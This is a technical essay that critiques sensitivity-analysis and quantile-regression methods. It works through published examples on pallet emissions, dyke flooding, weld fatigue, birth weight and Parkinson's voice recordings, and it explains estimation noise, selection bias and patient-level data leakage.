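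The low sums in the middle bands are an estimation error, although each input alone does explain little there. $A$ and $B$ together determine the output exactly in every band, so $S_A + S_B + S_{AB}$ is always 1. The published rule for two inputs and 1,000 runs gives a grid of six by six cells. The band just below the median is narrower than one of these cells, so the average output barely differs between cells and the grid misses most of the interaction. The estimated sum would be only about a quarter. Helo and colleagues also tried polynomial approximations of the model, whose scores correctly added up to 1 in every band, but they consider this a reason not to use the approximations for detecting equifinality.

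With more inputs, part of the drop can be real, because fixing the output makes all the inputs depend on one another, and the scores leave out interactions among three or more of them.

Kozlova and colleagues divide each profile by its sum to remove this effect. They tested this on $A + B$, where the profiles differed between output bands before the division but not after it. But $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable in this model, so each must get half of the importance in every band regardless of the method.

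The linear model $X_1 + 2X_2$ from the discussion of MACQ is a harder test. Its output index is about 0.11 even though both slopes are constant. $X_2$ accounts for 80% of the variance over all runs, but when the runs are divided into fifths by output, its exact share is about 73% in the top and bottom fifths and about 54% in the middle three. In a narrow output band, neither input alone explains much of the variance, so nearly all of it counts as interaction, which the method divides equally between the two inputs.

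This value depends on the number of inputs and their relative importance, so it can't serve as a baseline for every model. An analyst could estimate a baseline for a given model by building a linear model with similar global scores and computing the linear model's output index.

### Pallets that reverse the effect of reuse

The first practical case is the carbon footprint of wooden transport pallets. A pallet's emissions from production, repair and disposal are spread over all its uses, so for $F$ customer trips and $N$ uses per pallet, the total is

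$$E = (E_{\text{production}} + E_{\text{repair}} + E_{\text{end-of-life}})\,\frac{F}{N} + E_{\text{transport}}\,F.$$

The pallet ends its life in a landfill or an incinerator. With landfill, the sum in brackets is positive, so more uses mean lower emissions. With incineration, the model subtracts emissions because burning the wood replaces fossil fuel. This can make the sum negative, in which case more uses mean higher emissions.

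*Uncovering heterogeneous effects in computational models for sustainable decision-making* (Kozlova, Moss and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this reversal, using simulation decomposition. In this method, the analyst divides the most important inputs into a few states, such as low and high, and colours each part of the output's histogram by the combination of states that produced it. Kozlova, Collan and Luukka introduced the method in a 2016 paper on investment projects.

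For the new analysis, Kozlova and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times. The output index was 0.54. End-of-life treatment had the highest global importance (0.44) but an index of only 0.03. The number of uses had an importance of 0.30 and an index of 0.20.

The index of 0.03 is low because variance doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative. If increasing the number of uses from 10 to 50 lowers emissions under landfill and raises them by the same amount under incineration, the number of uses contributes equally to the variance in both groups. In the extreme case of the cancelling model $s \cdot x$, $x$ explains all the variance in both halves when we split the rows by $s$, so the index of $s$ is exactly 0. Regional effect methods such as GADGET compare the shapes of curves and would separate the two halves immediately.

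The output index can still pick up a reversal indirectly. In $s \cdot x$ with a standard normal $x$, the profiles are the same in four of the five output bands, where $x$ alone determines the output. In the middle band, around 0, a given $x$ can produce a positive or a negative output, so $x$ and $s$ share the importance equally, which makes the output index 0.2. Similarly, end-of-life treatment was the most important input in the middle band of the pallet model, where runs with landfill and runs with incineration meet. The number of uses was most important in the outermost bands, and the amount of timber became influential in between, although its global importance was negligible.

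### Floods in 0.03% of runs

The second model describes a river behind a dyke. The water depth depends on the flow rate $Q$, the river's width $B$, its slope $\alpha$ and the Strickler coefficient $K_s$, which is higher for a smoother river bed:

$$H = \left(\frac{Q}{K_s B \sqrt{\alpha}}\right)^{0.6}.$$

The overflow is the height of the water surface minus the height of the top of the dyke, and a flood happens when it is positive. A third output is the cost of the dyke and of flooding. Dyke heights range from 2 to 9 m.

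Dividing the output of 100,000 runs into fifths gave indices of around 0.2, which Kozlova and colleagues call modest heterogeneity. But only about 0.03% of runs produced floods, so even the top fifth of water depths contained hundreds of runs without a flood for each run with one. The researchers therefore compared flood runs directly with all the others. They used 3 million runs, including roughly 900 to 1,000 floods, and repeated the analysis ten times.

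| Output | Index over fifths | Flood against no flood (mean) | Range over ten repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water depth | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.61–0.74 |
| Overflow | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.41 |

Without a flood, the flow rate accounted for most of the variance in water depth. During floods, the Strickler coefficient was the most important input. The result for cost is less reliable because every flood costs the same fixed amount, which leaves little variance.

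The importance of the Strickler coefficient during floods may depend heavily on its assumed distribution. The model draws the coefficient from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 7.5, excluding only values below 0. In 3 million runs, about 70 values should lie between 0 and 1. At the average flow rate, the formula gives a depth of about 2.5 m for a coefficient of 30 and more than 19 m for a coefficient below 1. Such runs overtop any dyke in the model, and a few dozen of them could dominate the variance among fewer than a thousand floods. An engineer should check whether such low values are physically possible before acting on this result.

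Small regions also inflate the scores. When an input has no effect, the average output still differs between its bins by chance. With $M$ bins and $N$ runs, an irrelevant input receives a first-order score of about $(M-1)/(N-1)$. With eight inputs, ten bins for each and a three-by-three grid for each of the 28 pairs, the scores would add up to about

$$\frac{8 \times 9 + 28 \times 4}{N - 1} = \frac{184}{N-1}$$

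even if all the inputs were irrelevant.

Helo and colleagues had earlier run the model 100,000 times and obtained only 23 floods. The scores for overflow during floods added up to more than 8, and the formula gives 8.4 for noise alone, so the result was almost entirely noise. With a million runs they obtained 316 floods and a sum near 1, which they took as a sign that the sample was large enough, but noise alone would give 0.58. They also found that all the inputs except dyke height had fairly similar importance during floods. One of these inputs, the length of the river section, varies by at most 0.2% from its mean and changes the water depth by less than a centimetre in a typical flood, so its apparent importance must be noise.

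Kozlova and colleagues later warned that a sum near 1 does not prove that the estimates are reliable. In their ten repetitions, the sum for water depth during floods ranged from 0.31 to 0.97, while the index varied much less. They regard this stability as a benefit of dividing by the sum. But noise would still contribute about 0.19 in every repetition to sums that average 0.65, so a stable index can still be biased.

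### Entering a region and varying within it

Dyke height was the most important input for overflow across all runs, but it mattered much less among the runs that flooded. Town planners who read only the flood profile might conclude that building higher dykes would achieve little. That profile shows why some floods are worse than others, but planners also want to know what prevents floods.

Raguet and Marrel have separate names for these analyses. Target sensitivity analysis measures how much an input influences whether the output enters a critical region. One way to do this is to replace the output with an indicator that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, then compute the indicator's first-order Sobol indices.

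Conditional sensitivity analysis uses only the runs inside the region and measures what makes the output vary there. Spear and Hornberger's comparison is a target analysis, and the profiles behind the heterogeneity index are conditional. Raguet and Marrel also observe that many later users of regional sensitivity analysis split the output at more or less arbitrary points. Splitting the output into fifths is similarly arbitrary unless the boundaries mean something in practice.

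Both kinds of analysis are difficult when few model runs fall in the region. *Statistical developments for target and conditional sensitivity analysis* (Marrel and Chabridon, 2021) reduces the loss of information by replacing the sharp boundary with a weight that changes gradually, so that runs close to the region also contribute. It applies the method to a simulated severe accident in a nuclear reactor.

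The distinction also matters in the third case, a model of fatigue in welded steel. Its output is a measure of stress at the weld, and its inputs are the residual stress left by welding, the ratio of the lowest to highest load in each cycle, the steel's strength, and a stress factor that depends on the weld's shape.

| Input | Global importance | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stress | 0.52 | 0.41 |
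| Stress ratio | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Steel grade | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Weld stress factor | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The output index was 0.38. The weld stress factor ranked last in both columns, but it was the most important input in the top fifth of the output. Kozlova and colleagues present it as an input that becomes important in an extreme region.

The earlier simulation decomposition in the 2023 binning paper suggests a simpler reason. Strong steel with high residual stress made up 18% of its runs and had by far the highest average outputs, so such runs probably fill most of the top fifth. Residual stress and steel grade would then vary little within that band, so the weld stress factor would account for a larger share of the variance even if its effect is no larger than elsewhere. Reducing the residual stress would probably do more to keep a weld out of the top band than changing the weld stress factor.

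The decomposition also shows how the inputs interact. When residual stress is low, switching from reversed to pulsating loads raises the average output by 135 MPa in mild steel and 279 MPa in strong steel. When residual stress is medium or high, the same switch adds only about 40 MPa. At low residual stress, stronger steel lowers the average output by 68 MPa under reversed loads but raises it by 76 MPa under pulsating ones, a change of sign that the index for steel grade does not reflect.

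That index, 0.24, may also reflect the input ranges the researchers chose. Mild steel cannot hold very high residual stress, so the simulations used a narrower range of stress for mild steel. Based on the ranges in the 2023 paper, the standard deviation of residual stress is about three times as large in strong steel as in mild steel. Residual stress would therefore account for a larger share of the variance in strong steel even if each extra unit of stress had the same effect in both.

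### How many regions and how many runs

Kozlova and colleagues tested the index on the binary model and eight benchmark functions, using 131,072 runs of each and varying the number of regions from 2 to 15. The index often jumped when the number of regions rose from two to three. From four regions onwards it usually changed more smoothly, in many cases falling gradually. They recommend starting with five regions and trying several numbers if the model may oscillate or switch behaviour within a small region.

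For one function, the index kept alternating as the number of regions switched between odd and even. The cancelling model $s \cdot x$ shows how this can happen. With an even number of regions, a boundary falls at 0, all the profiles are the same and the output index is 0. With an odd number $q$, one region straddles 0 and the index is $1/q$. The index is therefore 0.33 with three regions, 0 with four and 0.2 with five.

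To test the effect of sample size, the researchers used five regions and repeated each analysis ten times. With about 100 runs, the estimates were unreliable, and the standard deviation between repetitions was often between 0.02 and 0.07. The standard deviation was typically below 0.01 with about 10,000 runs and close to 0 with 100,000. Evenly spaced quasi-random samples were no more precise than ordinary random ones. The researchers suggest about 10,000 runs as a practical starting point.

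Chance differences between bins help explain why so many runs are needed. Dividing 100 runs among five regions leaves 20 in each, so ten bins would contain two runs apiece. In a model with eight inputs, 1,000 runs leave 200 per region, and noise alone would produce scores that add up to about 0.92. With 10,000 runs, the total is about 0.09.

Small samples can make the index too high or too low. For one benchmark function with four inputs, they made the output index and two input indices too low and the other two input indices too high. Noise makes the profiles differ at random, which raises the index, but it also spreads importance across all the inputs, which can hide real differences.

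The recommended 10,000 runs are for regions of equal size. In the flood model, that many runs would produce about three floods. For a rare region, the number of runs inside it matters more than the total. An analyst can check whether there are enough by shuffling the output among those runs and recomputing the scores. If the sum of the scores hardly falls, the original profile was mostly noise.

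## Birth weight and what an effect on a quantile means

The heterogeneity index compares ranges of a model's output, whereas quantile regression estimates how features shift a chosen quantile of the outcome itself, such as the weight that a tenth of babies fall below. Birth weight is the standard example because low weights are the main concern. Koenker's *Quantile Regression* links weights under 2,500 g to later health problems and to educational attainment. *Headlights on tobacco road to low birthweight outcomes* (Bache, Dahl and Kristensen, 2008) cites estimated costs of $150,000 for a newborn of 800 g and $15,000 for one of 2,000 g. Ordinary regression describes the mean, which is around 3,500 g, well above these weights.

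### The pinball loss

Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which leads to the mean. Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. For an outcome $y$, a prediction $q$ and a quantile level $u$, it is

$$\rho_u(y, q) = \begin{cases} u\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-u)(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

Suppose $u$ is 0.1 and the prediction is 2,500 g. A baby of 3,000 g adds 0.1 × 500 = 50 to the loss, and a baby of 2,000 g adds 0.9 × 500 = 450. Raising the prediction by a gram reduces the loss by 0.1 for each heavier baby and increases it by 0.9 for each lighter one. Raising it therefore reduces the total loss until a tenth of the babies weigh less than the prediction, which is then the 10% quantile.

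Suppose five babies weigh 2,000, 2,800, 3,200, 3,500 and 4,000 g, and $u$ is 0.25. The total loss is 1,375 for a prediction of 2,000 g, 1,175 for 2,800 g and 1,475 for 3,200 g. The best prediction is 2,800 g, which is the 25% quantile of the five weights. Their mean is 3,100 g.

Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, make the prediction a linear function of the features and choose the coefficients that minimize the total loss. Each quantile level has its own coefficients.

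### Smoking and prenatal care at three quantiles

Koenker's data cover 198,377 single births in the United States in June 1997 to mothers aged 18 to 45 who were recorded as black or white. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux fitted the same model in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (2007) and published its coefficients, shown here in grams. In the prenatal care rows, the comparison group is mothers who had their first visit in the first trimester.

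| Feature | Ordinary regression | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother smokes | −168 | −164 | −167 | −169 |
| No prenatal care | −184 | −310 | −145 | −83 |
| First visit in last trimester | +31 | +68 | −1 | −10 |
| Baby is a boy | +109 | +68 | +119 | +135 |

The coefficient for smoking is almost the same at all three quantiles, so the average describes it well. Each cigarette per day takes off a few more grams. For a mother who smokes 20 a day, the total reduction is 260 g at the 10% quantile and 233 g at the 90% quantile.

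The average hides much larger differences for prenatal care. Having no prenatal care is associated with a birth weight 310 g lower at the 10% quantile, nearly four times the difference at the 90% quantile. At the 5% quantile, Koenker puts the difference at nearly half a kilogram. Abrevaya's *The effects of demographics and maternal behavior*, which used births from 1992 and 1996, also found that race, education and prenatal care have larger effects at the lower quantiles, where ordinary regression understates them.

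The effect of a mother's weight gain in pregnancy on her baby's weight is a real case of false linearity. According to Koenker, when the mother has gained little, another pound adds about 30 g at the lowest quantiles of birth weight and 5 g at the highest. When she has gained 50 pounds, another pound adds 7 g at the lower quantiles and about 10 g at the upper ones. So as the mother gains more, the effect of each extra pound shrinks at the lower quantiles and grows at the upper ones. These opposite trends average to nearly a straight line, which is why ordinary regression suggests that each pound adds about the same weight however much the mother has already gained.

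These coefficients aren't necessarily causal. Delaying the first prenatal visit until the last trimester is associated with an extra 68 g at the 10% quantile, but Koenker suggests that the mothers who delay are those who feel confident about their pregnancies. Mothers who get no prenatal care probably also face other risks.

Smoking is also correlated with other characteristics of the mother. *The Effects of Birth Inputs on Birthweight* (Abrevaya and Dahl, 2008) therefore uses records that link births to the same mother. Bache and colleagues report that this approach gave much smaller smoking effects at every quantile than comparing different mothers did.

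### Similar mothers, the whole population and the lightest tenth

The coefficients in the table are effects on conditional quantiles, so they compare mothers who have the same other recorded features. A health ministry might instead ask how the 10% quantile of all birth weights would change if fewer mothers smoked.

In a linear model, the two questions have the same answer for means because group means average to the population mean, but group quantiles do not generally average to the population quantile. In the birth data, the 10% quantile is 2,183 g for babies of black mothers who smoke and did not finish high school, and 2,880 g for babies of white, college-educated non-smokers. A coefficient at the 10% quantile therefore mixes effects at weights well below the low-weight threshold with effects at weights well above it.

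Firpo and colleagues developed unconditional quantile regression for the population question and published it in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (2009). For a yes-or-no feature $x$, leaving other features aside, the effect on the population quantile $q_u$ is

$$\frac{P(Y > q_u \mid x = 1) - P(Y > q_u \mid x = 0)}{p_Y(q_u)},$$

where $p_Y(q_u)$ is the density of outcomes at the quantile. Suppose 16% of smokers' babies and 9% of other babies weigh less than the population's 10% quantile, and each gram around that weight contains 0.03% of all babies. If the share of smokers rises by one percentage point, another 0.07% of babies end up below the old quantile, and the quantile falls by 0.07/0.03 = 2.3 g. The formula gives −233 g, which is the same rate for a rise of 100 percentage points. It is exact only for small changes.

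To include other features, the researchers replace each outcome with

$$q_u + \frac{u - \mathbf{1}[Y \le q_u]}{p_Y(q_u)},$$

which takes one value for babies above the quantile and another for the rest, and run an ordinary regression on it. For the birth data, this gives the following coefficients.

| Feature | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother smokes | −206 | −166 | −136 |
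| No prenatal care | −387 | −111 | −11 |
| Baby is a boy | +64 | +120 | +144 |

Firpo and colleagues describe these results as fairly similar to the conditional ones, because the features explain little of the variation in birth weight. But the smoking coefficient now varies across quantiles, and a reader could conclude that smoking harms the smallest babies most.

A uniform effect produces almost the same numbers. Suppose that few mothers smoke, that the weights of non-smokers' babies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 550 g, and that smoking takes exactly 168 g off every baby. The formula then gives −202, −165 and −137 g. In the lower tail, babies become more common as weight increases, so the number pushed below the quantile is large relative to the density there. In the upper tail, babies become rarer as weight increases, so the number is small relative to the density.

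Comparing babies within an output band gives a smaller difference. In the same example, among the lightest tenth of babies, smokers' babies weigh on average only 31 g less than the others, because the band leaves out every baby above its upper limit. At the bottom of the distribution, a uniform loss of 168 g therefore produces an effect of −168 g on the conditional quantile, an effect of −202 g on the population quantile, and a gap of 31 g within the band.

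The conditional effect and the effect on the population's quantiles can also differ in sign. Firpo and colleagues studied the wages of 266,956 American men from 1983 to 1985. The conditional effect of union coverage on log wages was 0.29 at the 10% quantile, 0.20 at the median and 0.09 at the 90% quantile. The effects on the same quantiles of the population's log wages were 0.20, 0.35 and −0.14. Among similar workers, unions raise average pay and narrow pay differences. The best-paid union members still earn slightly more than the best-paid non-members among similar workers, but union membership makes a man less likely to be in the top tenth of all earners.

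The population effects can be interpreted as causal only if changing the share of smokers does not change the distribution of birth weights among smokers or among non-smokers. This assumption fails if the mothers who quit differ from those who keep smoking in ways the data do not record. Firpo and colleagues call the independence assumption behind their method highly restrictive for many economic questions.

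### Quantile effects from a black-box model

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Leveraging Black-Box Models to Assess Feature Importance in Unconditional Distribution*, estimate population quantile effects from an existing predictive model without retraining it. They write the outcome as the model's prediction plus a residual, $Y = f(x) + R$, and assume that the residual is independent of the features. The effect is then

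$$\beta_j(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_R(q_u - f(x))}{p_Y(q_u)}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right],$$

where $p_R$ is the density of the residuals. The fraction gives more weight to rows whose outcome is likely to be at the quantile, so $\beta_j(u)$ is the average slope among rows with outcome $q_u$. MACQ, by contrast, selects rows by their predictions and multiplies the slope by the feature's value.

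The residual density is hard to estimate because $q_u - f(x)$ often lies outside the range of the observed residuals. In a linear example, this happened for at least 45% of the rows at every quantile level. Zhou and Li extrapolate the density from the largest residuals. They also set the least important features to 0, one after another, and discard those that leave the estimated quantile unchanged apart from sampling error.

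The method was tested on simulated data with 1,000 rows and either 4 or 500 features, and each simulation was repeated 500 times. The feature $X_2$ always had a true slope of −5. In the first model, with four features and normal errors, its estimates ranged from −4.83 to −5.31 across five quantiles. In the same model with 500 features, the estimate was −0.03 at the 10% quantile and close to −5 at the other four.

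The results for changing effects are worse. The third model is

$$Y = 1 + 2\cos(X_1) - 5X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. High outcomes mostly come from low values of $X_2$, which tend to occur with low values of $X_1$, where the slope $-2\sin(X_1)$ is usually positive. By the formula, the effect of $X_1$ should be about −0.9 at the 10% quantile and +0.7 at the 90% quantile. With four features, Zhou and Li report −0.03 at every level. With 500, they report +0.69 at the 10% quantile and −0.96 at the 90% quantile, which are about the right sizes with the wrong signs, as if the quantile levels were in reverse order. The experiments therefore support the method for constant effects but not for effects that change between quantiles, which are the reason for using it.

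Quantile-oriented sensitivity indices measure importance instead of an effect. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021), in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, define the first-order index as the share of the expected pinball loss that disappears once $x_j$ is known:

$$S_j(u) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho_u\bigl(Y,\, q_u(Y \mid x_j)\bigr)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho_u(Y, q_u)\bigr]}.$$

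Here $q_u(Y \mid x_j)$ is the quantile among cases with the same value of $x_j$. If we replace the pinball loss with squared error and the quantiles with means, we get the first-order Sobol index.

In one example, $Y = X_1 - X_2$, where the inputs are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. Such inputs are usually small and occasionally very large. Both Sobol indices are 0.5, but the quantile-oriented indices, calculated from their definition, change with the quantile level.

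| Quantile level | Index of $X_1$ | Index of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Very high outputs come from large values of $X_1$, and very low outputs from large values of $X_2$. The slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere, so the indices change only because of the shape of the inputs' distributions. The indices show which input is most useful to know for predicting a high or low quantile, but they cannot show that its effect is larger there.

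### Babies who change places

The 10% quantile of birth weight is 310 g lower for babies whose mothers had no prenatal care. A quantile effect is the difference between two distributions at the same quantile, and the baby at the 10% quantile of one may be at a different quantile of the other. So even if the difference were entirely causal, it would not mean that each baby now in the lowest tenth would gain 310 g with care.

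Suppose there are only two babies, and we could see each one's weight both with and without smoking.

| | Without smoking | With smoking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby A | 2,600 g | 2,600 g | 0 g |
| Baby B | 2,800 g | 2,100 g | −700 g |
| Lighter of the two | 2,600 g | 2,100 g | −500 g |
| Heavier of the two | 2,800 g | 2,600 g | −200 g |

The effect is larger at the lower quantile, but smoking doesn't affect the baby who would have been lighter if neither mother had smoked. Smoking harms only baby B, who goes from being the heavier baby to the lighter one.

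The quantile effects of −500 and −200 g would apply to individual babies only under rank invariance, the assumption that each baby would have the same rank in the weight distribution with or without smoking. Baby A would then go from 2,600 to 2,100 g with smoking, and baby B from 2,800 to 2,600 g. If they swapped ranks instead, A would stay at 2,600 g and B would go from 2,800 to 2,100 g. The two distributions are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell which case is true. A randomised experiment would not settle it either, because we would observe only one of the two weights for each baby. The average change is −350 g in both cases, so average effects do not need this assumption.

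Bache and colleagues write the outcome as $Y = Q(U \mid x)$, where $U$ is a person's rank between 0 and 1 among people with features $x$. This equation always describes the distributions correctly. Rank invariance is the further assumption that a baby's $U$ would be the same whether or not the mother smoked. They also cite a study that gives reason to doubt this assumption, because it found that the link between smoking and birth weight depended on variants of two of the mother's genes. If smoking reduces birth weight much more for babies of susceptible mothers, some babies will probably have a different rank than they would have had if their mothers had not smoked.

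### Why small babies of smokers die less often

Low birth weight is a concern mainly because small babies are more likely to die. Among low-weight babies, however, those of smokers have lower mortality than those of non-smokers. *The Birth Weight "Paradox" Uncovered?* (Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán, 2006) examines this birth-weight paradox using US births from 1991. Infants of smokers died 1.55 times as often as other infants overall, but 0.79 times as often among infants under 2,500 g.

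Their explanation is selection. A baby can be small because the mother smoked or because of something more dangerous, such as a birth defect. If a non-smoker's baby is small, smoking cannot be the reason, so a more dangerous cause is more likely.

An invented example shows that this can reverse the comparison. It has 100,000 babies of non-smokers and 100,000 of smokers. In each group, 1% have a serious condition that always makes them small. Among the others, 4% of non-smokers' babies and 10% of smokers' babies are small. The risk of death for non-smokers' babies is 20% with the condition and 0.4% without it. Smoking multiplies both risks by 1.5, and weight itself has no effect on survival.

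| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Small babies with the condition | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 200 | 300 |
| Small babies without the condition | 3,960 | 9,900 |
| Deaths among them | 16 | 59 |
| Mortality of small babies | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Mortality of all babies | 0.60% | 0.89% |

Smoking raises every baby's risk of death by half, but small babies of smokers die about a quarter less often than small babies of non-smokers. This reversal requires a hidden cause that is both dangerous and fairly common among small babies. Here, that cause is a condition found in one in five small babies of non-smokers and one in eleven small babies of smokers. If the condition were ten times rarer, mortality among small babies would be almost equal in the two groups, at 0.88% and 0.89%.

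In this example, small babies of non-smokers die about eleven times as often as heavier ones, even though weight has no effect on survival. *Birth weight and mortality* (2006) considers whether something similar could be true of real births. Preterm delivery does not fully explain why small babies die more often. If weight itself is not a cause of death, other factors that reduce weight and raise mortality would have to account for the association between the two, which is one of the strongest in epidemiology. We could then infer little about how many deaths smoking causes from an effect of −168 g on birth weight.

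Another argument, covered in the symposium *Problems and Paradoxes in Perinatal Epidemiology*, is that studying live births instead of all fetuses at risk can cause bias. Suppose 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers are still pregnant at 32 weeks. That week, 200 smokers give birth and 8 of the babies die, while 100 non-smokers give birth and 5 of the babies die. Mortality among the babies born is 4% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers. Among all the fetuses that could have been born that week, it is 8 in 10,000 for smokers and 5 in 10,000 for non-smokers. Counting this way removes the paradox without assuming any hidden condition, but it does not explain why the non-smokers' babies born that week were more likely to die.

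## Inferring Parkinson's subtypes from a sensitivity curve

The birth records state which mothers smoked and which babies weighed under 2,500 g, so the groups in those comparisons were known. In *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, Pizarroso and colleagues apply α-curves, which average a model's slopes with increasing weight on the steepest ones, to voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. From the shape of the curves, they suggest that some voice features matter more for certain kinds of patient, although nobody had recorded such groups.

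### From voice recordings to subtypes

The recordings come from 42 people with early-stage Parkinson's who took part in a six-month trial of a device for monitoring symptoms at home. The researchers trained a network to predict the total score on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (UPDRS), a clinician's rating of how far the disease has progressed. The network had one hidden layer of 15 sigmoid neurons and eight inputs: sex and seven voice measures. Among these, jitter is how much the length of the vocal cycle changes from one cycle to the next, and shimmer is how much the amplitude varies. Pitch period entropy also measures irregular pitch, but on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to how people hear pitch.

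The researchers ranked the inputs with the same four methods as in the housing example.

| Method | Leading inputs | Position of jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square slope | Sex, jitter and pitch period entropy | Near the top |
| α-curves | Sex on average, jitter and pitch period entropy by α = 4 | At the top from α = 4 |
| SHAP | Jitter, with shimmer far behind | First |
| Permutation importance | Detrended fluctuation analysis, a measure of self-similarity in the signal | Strongly negative |

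On average, the network was most sensitive to sex, followed closely by jitter and pitch period entropy. The curve for sex rose only slightly, which Pizarroso and colleagues interpret as a fairly consistent effect across patients. The other two curves rose faster and had overtaken it by α = 4. They write that this "might be associated with different subtypes" of the disease, and cite a study by Tsanas and Arora in which subtypes affected the voice differently.

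The paper presents the subtypes only as a possibility, and its caveat that α-curves describe the model and not necessarily the data applies here too. But it states as a finding that jitter and pitch period entropy are more important for specific cohorts of patients, and the curves do not establish that either.

The negative permutation score for jitter is a warning sign, because much of the subtype idea depends on this feature. Location also had negative scores in the housing model, which makes a calculation mistake more likely, since otherwise two networks would have to have learned a strong effect in the wrong direction. But if the score is correct, the network's response to jitter made its predictions worse, so its steep slopes are a poor guide to the disease.

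The paper prefers the slope-based rankings because they agree best with earlier research. Much of that research compares people with Parkinson's to healthy people, whereas the network predicts severity among patients. Jitter could be high in everyone with the disease and still predict severity poorly.

### Which recordings are steep

Suppose the slope on sex is 1 in every recording, and the mean absolute slope on jitter is 0.95. Here are three ways the slopes on jitter could vary, with the resulting heights of the α-curve.

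| Absolute slopes on jitter | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 in 20% of recordings, 0 in the rest | 0.95 | 2.12 | 3.18 |
| 1.5 in half of the recordings, 0.4 in the other half | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.27 |

Jitter starts just below sex and overtakes it well before α = 4 in all three cases. The first two contain distinct groups of recordings, but the third is a continuum with no groups. The paper also takes the early lead of jitter and pitch period entropy as a sign that they have a notable impact on most patients. This does not follow, because jitter has no effect in 80% of the recordings in the first case.

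With enough precision, the whole curve would distinguish these cases, since the paper shows that it contains the same information as the moments of the absolute slopes. But even a perfect curve cannot show which recordings are steep, because shuffling the slopes among the recordings would leave it unchanged. If a fifth of the recordings were steep, they could be all the recordings from about eight patients, or a fifth of the recordings from each of the 42. The first pattern might reflect a subtype, while the second would mean that the network's response varies within each person.

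Such variation could come from curvature alone. A sigmoid neuron is steepest in the middle of its range, so the network may respond strongly to jitter only between certain values. A patient whose jitter moves in and out of that range would belong to the sensitive "cohort" on some days and not on others. Jitter and pitch period entropy are also probably correlated, since both measure irregular pitch, and correlation can make both slopes steeper, as with latitude and longitude in California.

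The paper makes a similar inference from the almost parallel curves of shimmer and two other voice measures, suggesting that these features may matter in groups of patients of similar size. Parallel curves are weak evidence for this, and they don't show whether the groups contain the same patients.

The researchers had already computed a slope for every recording, so they could have listed the steepest 5%, about 294 recordings, and counted how many patients they came from. Two patients could have supplied nearly all of them.

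### 5,875 recordings of 42 people

The dataset's documentation, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (2009), lists 5,875 recordings. It mentions around 200 per patient, but 5,875 recordings from 42 patients average about 140 each. It also states that the UPDRS scores are linearly interpolated, so the score for a recording made between two clinic visits lies on a straight line between the clinicians' ratings. If each patient had three ratings, for example, all 5,875 scores would come from 126 clinical assessments.

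Repeated recordings of the same person add much less information than recordings of new people. For an average over $n$ recordings, with $m$ per patient, the equivalent number of independent recordings is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between patients. If 90% of the variance in the UPDRS scores lies between patients, the 5,875 recordings are worth about 47 independent ones. The comparison between men and women rests on even fewer people in each group.

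A steep slope can therefore depend on very few people. Suppose two patients have jitter values 0.2 standard deviations apart, similar values for everything else, and UPDRS scores of 20 and 40. A network that fits both patients must have a slope of about 100 points per standard deviation between them. With 140 recordings each, the two patients would visibly change the α-curve, but the slope might disappear if either had not joined the trial.

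The researchers saw part of this problem and left out age because it stayed constant for each patient during the trial and so acted as an identifier. Sex is also constant, although it identifies patients far less precisely. A combination of seven voice measures may identify patients quite well, even if each measure varies from day to day.

Pizarroso and colleagues chose the network's settings by ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth, ten times. They do not mention keeping each patient's recordings in the same tenth. If they assigned recordings at random, a typical test recording would have about 126 recordings of the same person in the training data. Settings that help the network recognise individuals would then score better, and these settings may also produce steep slopes between people with similar voices.

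The paper does not report the network's prediction error. Language Log's *Speech-based quantification of Parkinson's Disease* quotes an earlier analysis of nearly 6,000 recordings from 42 patients, in which predictions were within about 2 UPDRS points of the clinicians' estimates. That analysis used other algorithms, so we can't assume the network is equally accurate. Even an error of 2 points is hard to judge without knowing how the researchers split the data into training and test sets. If a patient's score rises from 28 to 31 during the trial, a model can stay within 1.5 points by recognising the patient and always predicting 29.5, without having learned how Parkinson's affects the voice.

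### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use four imaginary people to explain the problem. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten identical measurements, and a model has to diagnose Parkinson's from walking speed.

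If the test person is not in the training data, the model misclassifies the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, so its accuracy is about 50%. If we split the measurements at random, the training data include the same person walking at the same speed, along with the diagnosis. The model's accuracy is then 100%, although it is no better at diagnosing anyone new.

They found a similar effect in smartphone data from 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. Random forests had an error rate of about 2% when they split the data by record, even with only two people. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to around 7% with 30 people and 30 folds.

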